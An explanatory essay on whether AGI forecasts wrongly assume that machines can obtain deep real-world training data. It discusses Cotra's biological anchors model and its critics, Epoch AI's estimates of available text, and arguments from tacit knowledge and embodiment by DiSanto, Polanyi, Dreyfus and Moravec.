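# Do AGI forecasts wrongly assume that machines can get deep real-world data?

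## The assumption and the terms needed to discuss it

Many forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, to arrive soon. This is partly because they presume that the data behind human intelligence is available to machines, which critics deny. This data is what a person takes in over a lifetime of looking, handling things, talking, working and making mistakes. Machines learn mostly from what people have written down, photographed or filmed. DiSanto (2023), in *Beyond Interpretable Benchmarks*, called it a "hasty assumption" that data of the depth people have is "readily accessible to machines". By contrast, the research organisation Forethought expects shortages of data to slow AI without stopping it, as its essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) explains.

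The two camps often misunderstand each other because "data", "available" and "AGI" each have several meanings in this debate. This section first describes what current models learn from.

### How a current model gets its abilities

A large language model is a neural network, a program in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. These strengths, called "weights", hold the model's knowledge. Training software, rather than an engineer, sets them by making small adjustments each time the model's output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, divides training into pretraining, which gives a model broad knowledge, and post-training, which refines it for use.

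Pretraining uses recordings. Software first cuts text into tokens, the units that a language model processes, which are on average a little shorter than a word. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a study of small language models, uses a nominal rate of 1.3 tokens per word, so a thousand-word letter is about 1,300 tokens. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls towards zero. The software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then moves on to the next stretch. This training can produce general abilities without being designed to teach any particular one, because such abilities improve the model's predictions. For example, a model will better predict the total at the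 foot of an invoice if its weights have come to encode addition.

Training datasets are very large. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents in unusual detail how a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained six open models. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages, and four of the smaller ones on 22 trillion. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's training text were synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model or simulator rather than recorded from people or the world. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

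After pretraining, developers usually show the model demonstrations (worked examples of a task done well) and then let it practise in training environments, which are real or simulated settings where a model acts, receives a score and learns from it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, give a copy of Excel as an example. The task might be to turn a raw dataset into a pivot table showing revenue by region. The model clicks and types, an automatic grader compares the result with a reference solution, and the training software shifts the weights towards whatever the better attempts had in common. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from them. Several of the interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or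 at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

The *K2-Horizon* team trained separate copies of its largest model this way in five domains, including search, tool use and office-style knowledge work. Each copy acted in a setting such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. The team then merged the copies into one model. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined them.

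So these systems no longer learn only by reading. In an environment, the model acts and learns from the result, which gives it experience of a sort. But somebody has to build the environment and decide what counts as success, and a copy of Excel doesn't include clients, late invoices or a managing director who wants a different profit figure.

### Scaling laws and sample efficiency

Forecasters rely heavily on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's error and its size, training data and computing power. For the models in *Reading Without a Reader*, for example, error fell roughly in proportion to *N*^−0.1, where *N* is model size, so a model ten times larger had about a fifth less error.

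These laws cover the amount of training data as well as model size. The best-known example is from 2022, when DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, compared two of its own models. Communications of the ACM reports that the newer model, Chinchilla, was a quarter the size of the older Gopher, was trained on four times as much data, and was 7% more accurate. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with model size multiplied by the number of tokens, so DeepMind got a better model from about the same computing power by putting more of it into data.

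A scaling law is also specific to the kind of data it was measured on. A curve fitted to web text predicts how well a larger model will predict web text. Anyone who extends the curve has to assume how well the same model would do at a job that hardly appears on the web, and where the next tenfold increase in data will come from, because neither can be read from the curve.

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that a young child hears roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while developers train many current language models on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. Forethought extends the term to cover generalisation, which is how far a skill learned in one situation carries over to another. Its reason is that a learner that needs a lot of data or generalises poorly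 does badly wherever data is scarce.

This concept implies that whether there is enough data depends on who or what is learning from it. A set of accountancy records far too small for a present-day model might be ample for a human trainee. Anyone who predicts a shortage is therefore also predicting, usually without saying so, how efficient future learners will be.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

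Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, sorts data shortages into those of quantity, quality and coverage. To see how these differ, suppose a developer wants a model to do the work of a company accountant.

A shortage of quantity means the developer has the right kind of data but needs more of it. For example, a model might train on, say, ten thousand bank reconciliations, in which an accountant matches a company's ledger against its bank statement. It gets most new ones right and would get more right after training on a hundred thousand.

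When quality is short, the developer may have plenty of examples of the right skill, but they teach it badly. The web has many answers to questions about tax and depreciation, but many of them were written by students or by people guessing on forums. The developer needs the same problems worked through step by step by somebody who knows the rules. A common way to raise quality is to throw out the bad answers, which reduces the quantity.

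Coverage is about whether the data shows a skill at all. Forethought gives the example of building a financial model in Excel. A dataset may contain plenty of finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built one. Similarly, an AI model can read thousands of published annual accounts, but they don't show the work that went into them, such as ringing a supplier about a missing invoice, deciding whether to believe a manager's explanation for a missing receipt, or redrafting a note to the auditors. Even a hundred times more accounts, or better ones, would not show that work.

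Coverage gaps have different causes, which affect whether anyone can close them. The drafts and emails are probably on the firm's own servers, but the firm may not want to share them. Nobody recorded the six-minute phone call. The accountant's sense that a set of figures looked wrong is harder still to capture, because it may be tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. If so, even a cooperative expert paid to explain it would leave something out. The firm might release the emails for money, and someone could record the next call. The hunch affects what the accountant checks next, so a future learner that observed enough accountants might pick it up, though that is a guess.

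The trillions of tokens quoted for current models measure only the quantity of training data. A sceptic who points to a job missing from that data is talking about coverage, and a developer cannot answer the objection by citing the dataset's size. Similarly, evidence that the supply of good web text is running low shows a limit on quantity, but does not show that any particular skill is out of reach.

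### Never, not now, and not by a given date

"Machines do not have the data" can refer to all possible machines, today's machines, or the machines of some future year. Writers on the subject often do not distinguish between these claims. For example, DiSanto writes that computers lack the capacity to experience the world but also that AGI is theoretically attainable, so it is unclear whether the obstacle is permanent.

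The claim that machines can never get deep real-world data is a claim about what is possible in principle. Anyone who makes it has to identify something in human experience that no sensor, robot or recording could supply, and then show that intelligence depends on it. If both parts hold, machines will never reach AGI, so there is no date to forecast. If the second part fails, machines may reach AGI without that experience. Either way, the argument is not a reason to move a forecast from 2030 to 2040.

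The claim that machines do not have the data now is about what developers hold, so people can check it. It may well be true of a given job and still tell us little about when AI will learn that job, because a dataset that does not exist today could be complete in two years.

The claim that machines will not have the data by the forecast date is the version that bears directly on a timeline, and it requires numbers that the other versions do not. If a learner needs *D* hours of recorded work to master a job, and people record *R* hours of it a year starting at time *t*, the data will be ready at *t* + *D*/*R*. In an invented example, the learner needs a million hours of accountancy and 500 accountants each record 1,000 hours a year, so collection takes two years. If the learner were ten times more sample-efficient, collection would take about ten weeks.

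Even the two years might not delay anything. If a forecaster thinks that the necessary computing power will arrive in 2029, and somebody starts recording accountants at the end of 2026, the data will be ready by the end of 2028 and the forecast doesn't change. Missing data delays the forecast date only if everything else is ready first. A critic who argues for a later date has to show that collection will start late, go slowly or need far more hours than the forecaster assumed, and the forecaster has to have made some assumption about collection.

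The formula flatters the optimist in one respect. It treats all hours as alike, so that doubling the number of accountants halves the wait. Some experience takes its own time. Whether it was right to write off a doubtful debt becomes clear only when the customer pays or goes bankrupt, perhaps three years later, and recording more accountants does not bring that day forward. (Old files may help, if somebody kept them.)

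### Which AGI

*D* also depends on what the forecaster means by AGI. Most definitions refer to cognitive tasks, and some add physical ones, which require quite different data.

An AI system that does AI research works entirely in software. The developer already has the code, experiment logs and results on its own machines, and when the system performs badly, the developer can observe the failure and build a training environment around it. The data is still incomplete. Forethought notes that examples of coding are plentiful, but examples of good research taste, the judgement about which experiment is worth running, are much scarcer. However, the missing data concerns work done within the developer's own company.

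Much of what a plumber knows is embodied experience, which a learner gains by sensing and acting through a body. It includes how much force a corroded joint can take before it shears, and how a damp wall feels compared with one that is only cold. Egocentric video, recorded from the point of view of the person doing the task, would show where the plumber looked and where the hands went, but not how much force the wrist applied. Developers of a robot plumber would have to collect that data in other people's houses, using instruments or robots that do the work.

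Some forecasts initially require only the first of these systems. They assume a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI software without a matching growth in hardware. AI first learns to do AI research, then improves itself quickly, and only afterwards learns the rest of the world's jobs from data about them. A forecaster who dates AGI from the automation of AI research therefore doesn't have to account for jobs such as plumbing. Those jobs do matter if the forecaster dates AGI from when machines can do every job, though the forecaster may argue that the improved AI would by then need very little data to learn them.

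The words "most or all" in the usual definition make a similar difference. If AGI means matching people at most cognitive tasks, a forecaster can concede that data is missing for a tenth of them and keep the same date. If it means matching people at all of them, the date depends on the task that takes longest to learn, so missing data for even one task can delay it. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who says the data for it won't exist by then may therefore both be right, if the first is counting only research done in software and the second is also counting physical work such as plumbing.

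## How AGI forecasts treat data

A forecaster's assumptions about data are easiest to see when the forecast shows all its working. The best-known forecast of this kind is the Biological Anchors model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) starts from the computing power of the human brain and ends with a probability distribution over dates. It forecasts transformative AI rather than AGI, and defines it as a system that would raise the world economy's growth rate from 3% a year to roughly 30%. A machine could meet that definition by automating science and engineering, without learning manual work such as plumbing.

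### From a brain to a date

The model first estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much. Computation is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single step of arithmetic. Cotra estimated the computation needed in six ways. Three start from the computing power of the human brain and differ only in the kind of training they assume. The other three use the genome, a human lifetime or the whole of evolution. She regarded one of the first three as the "naive default", which works as follows.

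Her central estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. She guessed that engineers would need about ten times as much to match it, so her machine uses *F* = 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second" (a second of thinking at human speed).

Cotra then estimated the size of the model. In the neural networks of 2020, each parameter (or weight) was typically used in 1 to 100 operations per output. She thought 0.1 to 10 outputs a second would match human speech and reaction times. She chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives *P* = 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

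Data enters the forecast because larger models need more of it for training. Cotra calculates the number of data points as 1,700 × *P*^0.8, where *P* is the number of parameters, a rule she based on scaling laws. For her machine, this gives about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

A data point in this sense can be as short as a word or as long as a career, depending on how long the learner has to act before anybody can tell whether it did well. Cotra called this time the effective horizon length, *H*. It is about a second for a model that predicts the next word and a few minutes at most for one that handles customer-service calls. But she thought a transformative system would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and under natural selection, it took whole generations to show which animals learned well. One trial of that ability might therefore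 last months or years. The default anchor uses a middle value of one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds.

The training computation *C* is the product of these numbers:

*C* = *F* × *H* × 1,700 × *P*^0.8 ≈ 10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

Cotra's own median for this anchor is about 10^38. She multiplied whole probability distributions, so multiplying her central values does not give her medians exactly. To turn the median into a date, she projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The forecast date is when a developer can afford the training run.

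The other anchors change one or more of the ingredients, and the final forecast is a weighted mixture of them all:

| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes by about age 32, scaled up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, data points of about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
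| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, data points of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (the default) | Brain-like network, data points of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra was less sure of *H* than of anything else in the calculation. Real training mixes long and short data points, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In one of her illustrations, 80% of the data is for the shortest skills, 80% of what remains is for skills about ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is then 15 minutes. If the share is 20% instead of 80%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. The result therefore depends on what kind of data the developer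 uses, but the calculation doesn't account for whether the developer can get that data.

### What the multiplication leaves out

In this formula, data can only make training more expensive. Suppose a developer can pay for 6.5 × 10^14 data points of a year each, or 650 trillion years of experience. If the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived had each lived fifty years, their combined experience would be less than a hundredth of that.

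Cotra imagined two sources for this data, neither of them human records. In one, copies of the machine would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds for subjective years at a time, at far more than human speed. In the other, the machine would spend a few subjective years trying to write a novel or prove a theorem, and a person would judge the result. Somebody would have to build those worlds and set those assignments. The formula accounts for running the machine, but has no term for building its world or for the chance that nobody knows how to build it.

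Cotra's forecast even leaves out the computation needed to run the training environment, because she expected it to be small next to the computation needed to run the learner. The forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* accepts this for anchors that use environments like today's, but doubts it for the evolution anchor, where the environment has to stand in for the natural world.

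Cotra's report includes a smaller example, the cost of training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. With 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour, she estimated that training would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million. She concluded that it was no surprise that nobody had done it, "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck". But by the same calculation, training would also require about 65 billion hour-long attempts at learning a game, and the $200 million covers the computation but no games. The formula therefore doesn't account for the possibility that a developer with enough money could still fail because there weren't enough different games to practise on.

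Cotra acknowledged the omission in one sentence of her report, saying that to be as precise as possible she would have to lower her probabilities somewhat, in case datasets and environments were not ready when the computation was. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she gave the same possibility as a reason the real date might be later than her model's.

### An objection and two replies

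An online commenter called greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, thought this sentence left out a problem big enough to undermine the whole analysis. In greghb's view, AI developers had been lucky with text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned by predicting the next word, and people had already written a vast amount for it to learn from, so its developers had an obvious use for more computing power. But if next-word prediction taught too little, they would be stuck until somebody worked out what else to train on. The only dataset that greghb thought anyone could specify as enough for AGI was a complete history of life on Earth.

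Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computing power for one training run could spend a tenth as much on 2,000 professionals, at $100,000 a year each for five years, to build training environments and collect data. This would need to work for only one job, as long as that job was transformative or dangerous. Kokotajlo also pointed out that people become generally intelligent from an ordinary lifetime of experience, so a learner that needs little data is clearly possible.

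Two thousand people who work 2,000 hours a year for five years put in 20 million hours, which is about 2,300 years of continuous experience. Cotra's default anchor needs 650 trillion. So on her assumptions the staff couldn't come close to supplying the data themselves. They would have to build environments where a machine could practise repeatedly, or the machine would have to be far more sample-efficient than she supposed. Either might happen, but the $1 billion budget doesn't guarantee it.

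greghb made a similar point about the human example. Evolution has already done much of the work on a baby's brain, whereas Cotra's model presumes the neural networks of 2020, which could do far less with a lifetime of experience. As for buying data, greghb suspected that it looks easy because the datasets people know about, such as translated documents and captioned videos, are the ones that were easy to make. greghb also doubted that language models were learning any physics from text, which later models plainly have.

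Cotra's calculation assigns zero probability to missing data. She described the 10% in the last row of the table as the chance that every anchor would fail "even given access to the requisite data and environments". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* likewise describes it as the chance that all the anchors greatly underestimate the computation needed. Kokotajlo thought that Cotra had allowed for the risk, because he took the 10% to cover obstacles of every kind and read about half of it as the chance that data would be a very strong bottleneck, but her wording doesn't support this.

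Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, mostly agreed with greghb. He considered greghb's objection one of the most compelling to the model, and stronger than the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He also rejected the idea that a single task would be enough. If there were five or more independent tasks whose automation would transform the world, he argued, it would be strange that such transformations have been so rare in history.

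He still found the model's dates reasonable. Computing power was the bottleneck at the time, and if data became the bottleneck instead, he expected developers to move their money and effort to data. They could draw on a fast-growing internet, record their own researchers and contractors, or design products to collect data from users. Automating science and engineering might be enough for transformative AI, and much of that work already leaves a digital record. He also guessed that the human environment was demanding mainly because people compete with one another. If so, AI systems that competed with each other might be a good enough substitute without an accurate copy of the physical world, although running them would take a lot of computation.

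Karnofsky's probabilities allow for the time needed to assemble data and environments. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he wrote that the model "acts as if" computing power were the only major obstacle, and that it probably is not. He used the model to set rough limits on the date of transformative AI, giving it at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%, partly because 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and environments, whereas developers would have had 40 years by 2060.

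### Counting the text

Neither side in that exchange had a figure for how much data there was. Epoch AI published an estimate for text in 2022 and a much larger one in 2024. The 2024 estimate was about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It included only text good enough for training and allowed for models training on the same text more than once.

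In 2022, Epoch had estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024. Its estimate grew about thirtyfold in two years, mostly because researchers had found better ways to use existing text. They found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than hand-picked books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models can repeat the same data several times without getting much worse, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

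Epoch AI combined two projections to estimate when developers will have used all the available training text. One was based on the past growth of training datasets, and the other on how much data would be needed to match the expected growth in computing power. The 80% confidence interval runs from 2026 to 2032.

Much of that spread comes from how developers choose to train. For a fixed amount of training computation, a model is most accurate when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If developers keep to that ratio, there is enough text for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which Epoch AI expected in 2028. But they often "overtrain", giving a smaller model more text than that ratio, because smaller models are cheaper to run. With fivefold overtraining the text lasts until 2027, and with hundredfold overtraining it would have run out by 2025.

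The ratio of 20 to 1 comes from the DeepMind research that produced Chinchilla and is about ten times what Cotra's rule gives for her brain-sized machine. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast noted that changing only this ratio would make her model's dates later, but that it was less clear whether other settings, such as the machine's size, should change too.

A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP is also small beside Cotra's anchors. Only the lifetime anchor, with 5% of the weight, has a median below it. Epoch AI calculated that developers could use up to about a hundred times more computation on the same text by making models larger, before the gains level off. That gives 5 × 10^30 FLOP, still short of the 10^31 for the short-horizon anchor. The comparison is rough, because algorithms have improved since 2020 and Cotra did not mean her machine to learn only from text. Even so, a short-horizon training run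 that consisted of next-word prediction would have needed far more text than Epoch thinks exists, and her calculation would not have shown the shortage.

Epoch counted only public text written by people. It excluded images and video because it considered text the likelier bottleneck, and private messages because of legal problems and because rival companies hold them. It also excluded synthetic data, which had by then reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas, such as mathematics and code. The 300 trillion figure therefore measures the quantity of one kind of record and doesn't measure gaps in coverage.

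As of December 2026, the forecast period has begun, but published dataset sizes are still well below the estimate. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for its larger V4 model, about a ninth of the estimated 300 trillion and a third of the low end of Epoch's interval. Companies that keep their figures secret may be closer to the limit. Epoch AI did not expect progress to stop at that limit. It thought that keeping up the pace after 2030 would require new methods, and that developers would probably find them because they would spend much more on data once it became scarce. Karnofsky made the same argument but allowed more time.

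### What went wrong with the dates

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, and most forecasters now expect AGI well before then. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, compares her inputs with what has happened since. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but she left out the growing length of training runs. Her big mistake was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured figure was about 200%. As a result, she expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

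She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative system, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Astral Codex Ten explains that image classification was by then an easy problem with few improvements left to find, and that progress on harder problems has been much faster. Using the measured growth rates in a later version of the model, by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, brings its forecast date forward to about 2030.

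Nobody has built transformative AI yet, so this tests the model's inputs, not its date or the effect of the missing data. Leaving out a possible cause of delay can only make a forecast too early, so the omission cannot explain why Cotra's dates now look too late. If it made them earlier at all, the mistake about algorithms outweighed it.

The growth rates also show that data has little effect on the date in a model of this kind. At 3.6-fold growth, needing ten times as much data delays a machine's forecast arrival by less than two years, since 3.6^1.8 is about 10. At 10.7-fold growth, the delay is less than one year. The forecast date stays the same even if the data does not exist.

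The figure for algorithmic progress may already include some improvement in data. If a developer cleans up a dataset and then reaches the same score with half the computation, a measure of the computation needed to reach a given score will include this saving as algorithmic progress. Better data would then be part of why AI has beaten Cotra's forecast, at least for skills that the existing data covers.

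The correction also weakens the main defence of leaving data out. Karnofsky could accept the omission because the model's dates were decades away, which gave developers time to collect the missing data. If a forecaster moves the date to 2030 because algorithms have improved faster than expected, that doesn't show that anyone will collect data faster. Karnofsky was unsure in 2021 that 15 years would be enough, and 2030 is about four years away.

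### Other kinds of forecast

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the main forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of the text, which the researchers checked and revised. They credit models such as Cotra's with using measurable quantities and making forecasters state their assumptions. They also warn that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, that modest changes to the inputs can move the forecast date by decades, and that nobody has shown that a machine with as much computing power as a brain would be an AGI. No one has systematically and independently replicated Cotra's or Davidson's model.

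The supply of data isn't on that list of weaknesses; Sarma and colleagues treat it as something experts disagree about. Those who expect current methods to reach AGI think synthetic data and better training can make up for a shortage, while some of those who expect to need new methods count data scarcity among the limits of current ones. This describes the dispute fairly but doesn't give forecasters a number to use in their models.

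The other methods in the review do not supply one either. A survey asks researchers for a date, and they may not have thought about data before answering. Prediction markets combine such judgements without recording the reasons. Extending a trend is the method closest to current evidence, and the best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which AI agents succeed half the time. According to Sarma and colleagues, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

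That trend accounts for data only implicitly. It partly reflects whatever developers did to get data between 2019 and 2025, and anyone who extends it assumes that developers will keep getting the data they need for longer and longer tasks. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, where examples are plentiful and a computer can often check the result. Sarma and colleagues note that extending a trend cannot predict a plateau. If data for month-long projects is much harder to get than data for hour-long ones, the trend will not show it until agents have already begun to fall behind the forecast.

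## The argument that human experience is out of machines' reach

greghb, the commenter who objected to Cotra's model, worried that nobody knew what data an AGI should train on. DiSanto makes a bolder claim. People become intelligent by living in the world, the argument goes, and a computer doesn't live in it. However much computing power arrives, the machines will have nothing suitable to learn from.

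DiSanto, then at California Baptist University, finished the first version, *Analyzing the Contextual Shortcomings of Artificial General Intelligence*, in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The September 2023 revision, retitled *Beyond Interpretable Benchmarks*, makes the same basic argument, which draws on philosophy and psychology rather than experiments.

### The steps of the argument

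As numbered premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Brains and artificial neural networks process information in similar ways. Both take something in from outside and change in response, and researchers have modelled some networks on particular brain regions.
2. People are nevertheless far ahead of machines in general intelligence. If the processing is alike, the gap must lie in what each of them perceives.
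3. Human experience is continuous, comes through many senses and is mostly unconscious. A person makes tens of thousands of conscious decisions a day, and the body keeps responding to its surroundings even in sleep.
4. A machine learns from a dataset that people have collected, labelled and cleaned, so it sees only what somebody thought worth including.
5. Human experience and machine datasets therefore cannot be compared, and a machine that learns from datasets will not reach human-level intelligence.

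The argument is hard to dismiss because DiSanto concedes that the computing power needed to train an intelligent model is "not unreasonable", that the learning machinery is sound, and that AGI is possible in theory. DiSanto compares the machine to somebody who could learn the times tables but missed second grade and has never seen them. A forecaster who points to faster chips therefore hasn't answered the objection, which is about what the training data covers.

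### What experience is supposed to supply

DiSanto names three things that human data has and machine data lacks. The most important is generalisable experience, which people can apply to situations they have never met. A juror, for example, can weigh a suspect's testimony, an eyewitness account and the physical evidence together. DiSanto thought that separate neural networks might handle a forensic sketch, a testimony and an alibi fairly well, but that nobody could combine their outputs into a sensible conclusion. The example is dated because a single current model can take in all three at once, though that doesn't mean it can weigh them as well as a good juror would.

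Generalisation also seems out of place on this list, because it is something a learner does with data rather than something the data contains. DiSanto even quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which describes the learner. If people learn more from an experience than a machine would from the same experience, part of the gap lies in the processing, and the first premise is wrong.

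DiSanto's next argument concerns emotion and moral responsibility. People have a lifetime to work out what they value, and they can apply those values to cases they know little about. A fiscal conservative who hears of a new market regulation can guess that they will dislike it before reading the details. A machine, DiSanto writes, can only memorise what it "believes" is right and wrong. But DiSanto also accepts that accuracy doesn't require emotion and that emotion often reduces it. If a forecaster defines AGI by the tasks it can do, a lack of emotion matters only for tasks that depend on it. Comforting a widow might be one, but a machine could predict the fiscal conservative's reaction without emotion, because plenty of fiscal conservatives have written down what they think of regulations.

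The third item is implicit prioritisation, which the 2022 version called "significance cognition". Tom spends an hour watching a silly film, while Jim spends an hour at his father's funeral. Jim will remember far more of his hour, and it will affect more of his later decisions, even though he never decides that it should. DiSanto argues that a machine would give both hours equal importance.

This is partly true of how language models learn. In ordinary pretraining, an error on a word from a film review counts the same as an error on a word from a eulogy. The training software does make larger adjustments where the model predicted badly, so some passages change the model more than others. But a passage that is hard to predict isn't necessarily important. A model predicts a list of random digits badly every time and learns almost nothing from it. Jim has a stake in what happened, and the model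 doesn't. The example doesn't show whether a machine needs such a stake or could learn from millions of written accounts that funerals matter more than silly films.

### Tacit knowledge, skill and movement

The idea that people know more than they can write down is much older than language models. Its best-known source is Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he started from the example of a cyclist, who keeps her balance without being able to say how and may even have a wrong theory of how she does it.

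Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person attends to one thing by relying on many others. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on his bat and muscles, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. He can't describe what he is relying on while he relies on it. Teaching doesn't convey the whole skill, because a pupil who follows the instructions still has to discover the knack. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but can't use them until he has practised at the bedside.

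This gives DiSanto's case a needed reason why even a complete library would leave some skills out, which is that the writers couldn't have put them in. But some of Polanyi's examples also show the limits of the point. In one, Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated when shown pictures of Harry Gold, his suspected accomplice. He recognised Gold only after seeing a film of him walking about. Fuchs presumably couldn't have put into words what he recognised, but the camera had recorded it.

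Polanyi also describes experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which were followed by an electric shock. They began to expect the shock at the right syllables, yet named the wrong ones when asked. They had learned from examples without being able to state a rule. A neural network can also learn from examples without being given a rule, which is why computers can now recognise faces although no programmer can say exactly what makes a face familiar. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle to writing an expert's rules into a program, but less of one when the program can learn from recordings of the expert at work.

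Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart took the argument to AI researchers. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988) thought that programs that stored common sense as a list of facts and rules had failed because common sense is mostly know-how. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years learns to respond sensibly to a spill without any theory of physics. There may be no theory of everyday physics for a programmer to write down.

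*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) describes skill as progressing from rules to intuition. A chess beginner applies rules about the value of pieces and control of the centre, a better player sees that the king's side is weak, and for a master the right move comes to mind. The paper adds that if you describe a conversation or a hammering job to a skilled person and ask what he would do, his answer is unreliable and changes with the wording of the description. This is a problem for anyone hoping to collect expertise by asking for it.

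Neural networks don't need written rules, so they escape that criticism, but the brothers thought these networks would face a different one. A network has to treat new cases like old cases of the same type, and it isn't clear what counts as the same type. The brothers retell a legend about an early network that the US army trained to spot tanks half hidden behind trees. It did well on pictures from the original set, including ones it had not trained on, but failed completely on new ones. Somebody then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

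Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared the brain's size, structure, initial connections and socialisation. In their 1988 essay, they had also listed as requirements needs, desires, emotions and a humanlike body that can be injured. DiSanto treats the body mainly as a source of data, but for the Dreyfus brothers it also determines what counts as relevant. To take an invented example, an animal that can bleed has a reason to group a knife with broken glass rather than with a spoon.

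The tank story is equally good evidence that the network needed more varied training data. A few photographs of tanks on cloudy days would have stopped it from relying on the weather, without giving it a body. People have also written a great deal about being cut by knives and broken glass, so a model may be able to learn from text which things people see as similar. The brothers' more general worry was that tens of thousands of examples leave a network's connections largely undetermined, so two networks that agree on every training case may disagree completely on a new one. Today's networks have vastly more connections than those of 1992 and still generalise far better, contrary to what this argument would have led one to expect.

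Neither Dreyfus brother held that human experience was permanently out of machines' reach. In *Mind Over Machine*, Dreyfus (1986) wrote that a machine would need a body and a society more or less like ours. By 1992 the brothers' practical advice was to give learners better access to the relevant parts of a domain so that they could learn from experience. Developers do something close to this today when they build training environments.

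The roboticist Hans Moravec made the observation about movement in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He noted that computers could play checkers like an adult, but that it was hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Hubert Dreyfus had made a similar point in 1972 in *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, writing that computers did best at the "higher" reasoning once thought uniquely human and struggled with abilities that people share with animals. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a modern example. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

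Moravec's explanation was that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of evolution, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems difficult only because people have had so little time to get good at it. If so, a machine lacks much more than one lifetime's experience, because a baby inherits the results of its ancestors' successes and failures, while a robot has to get them from somewhere else.

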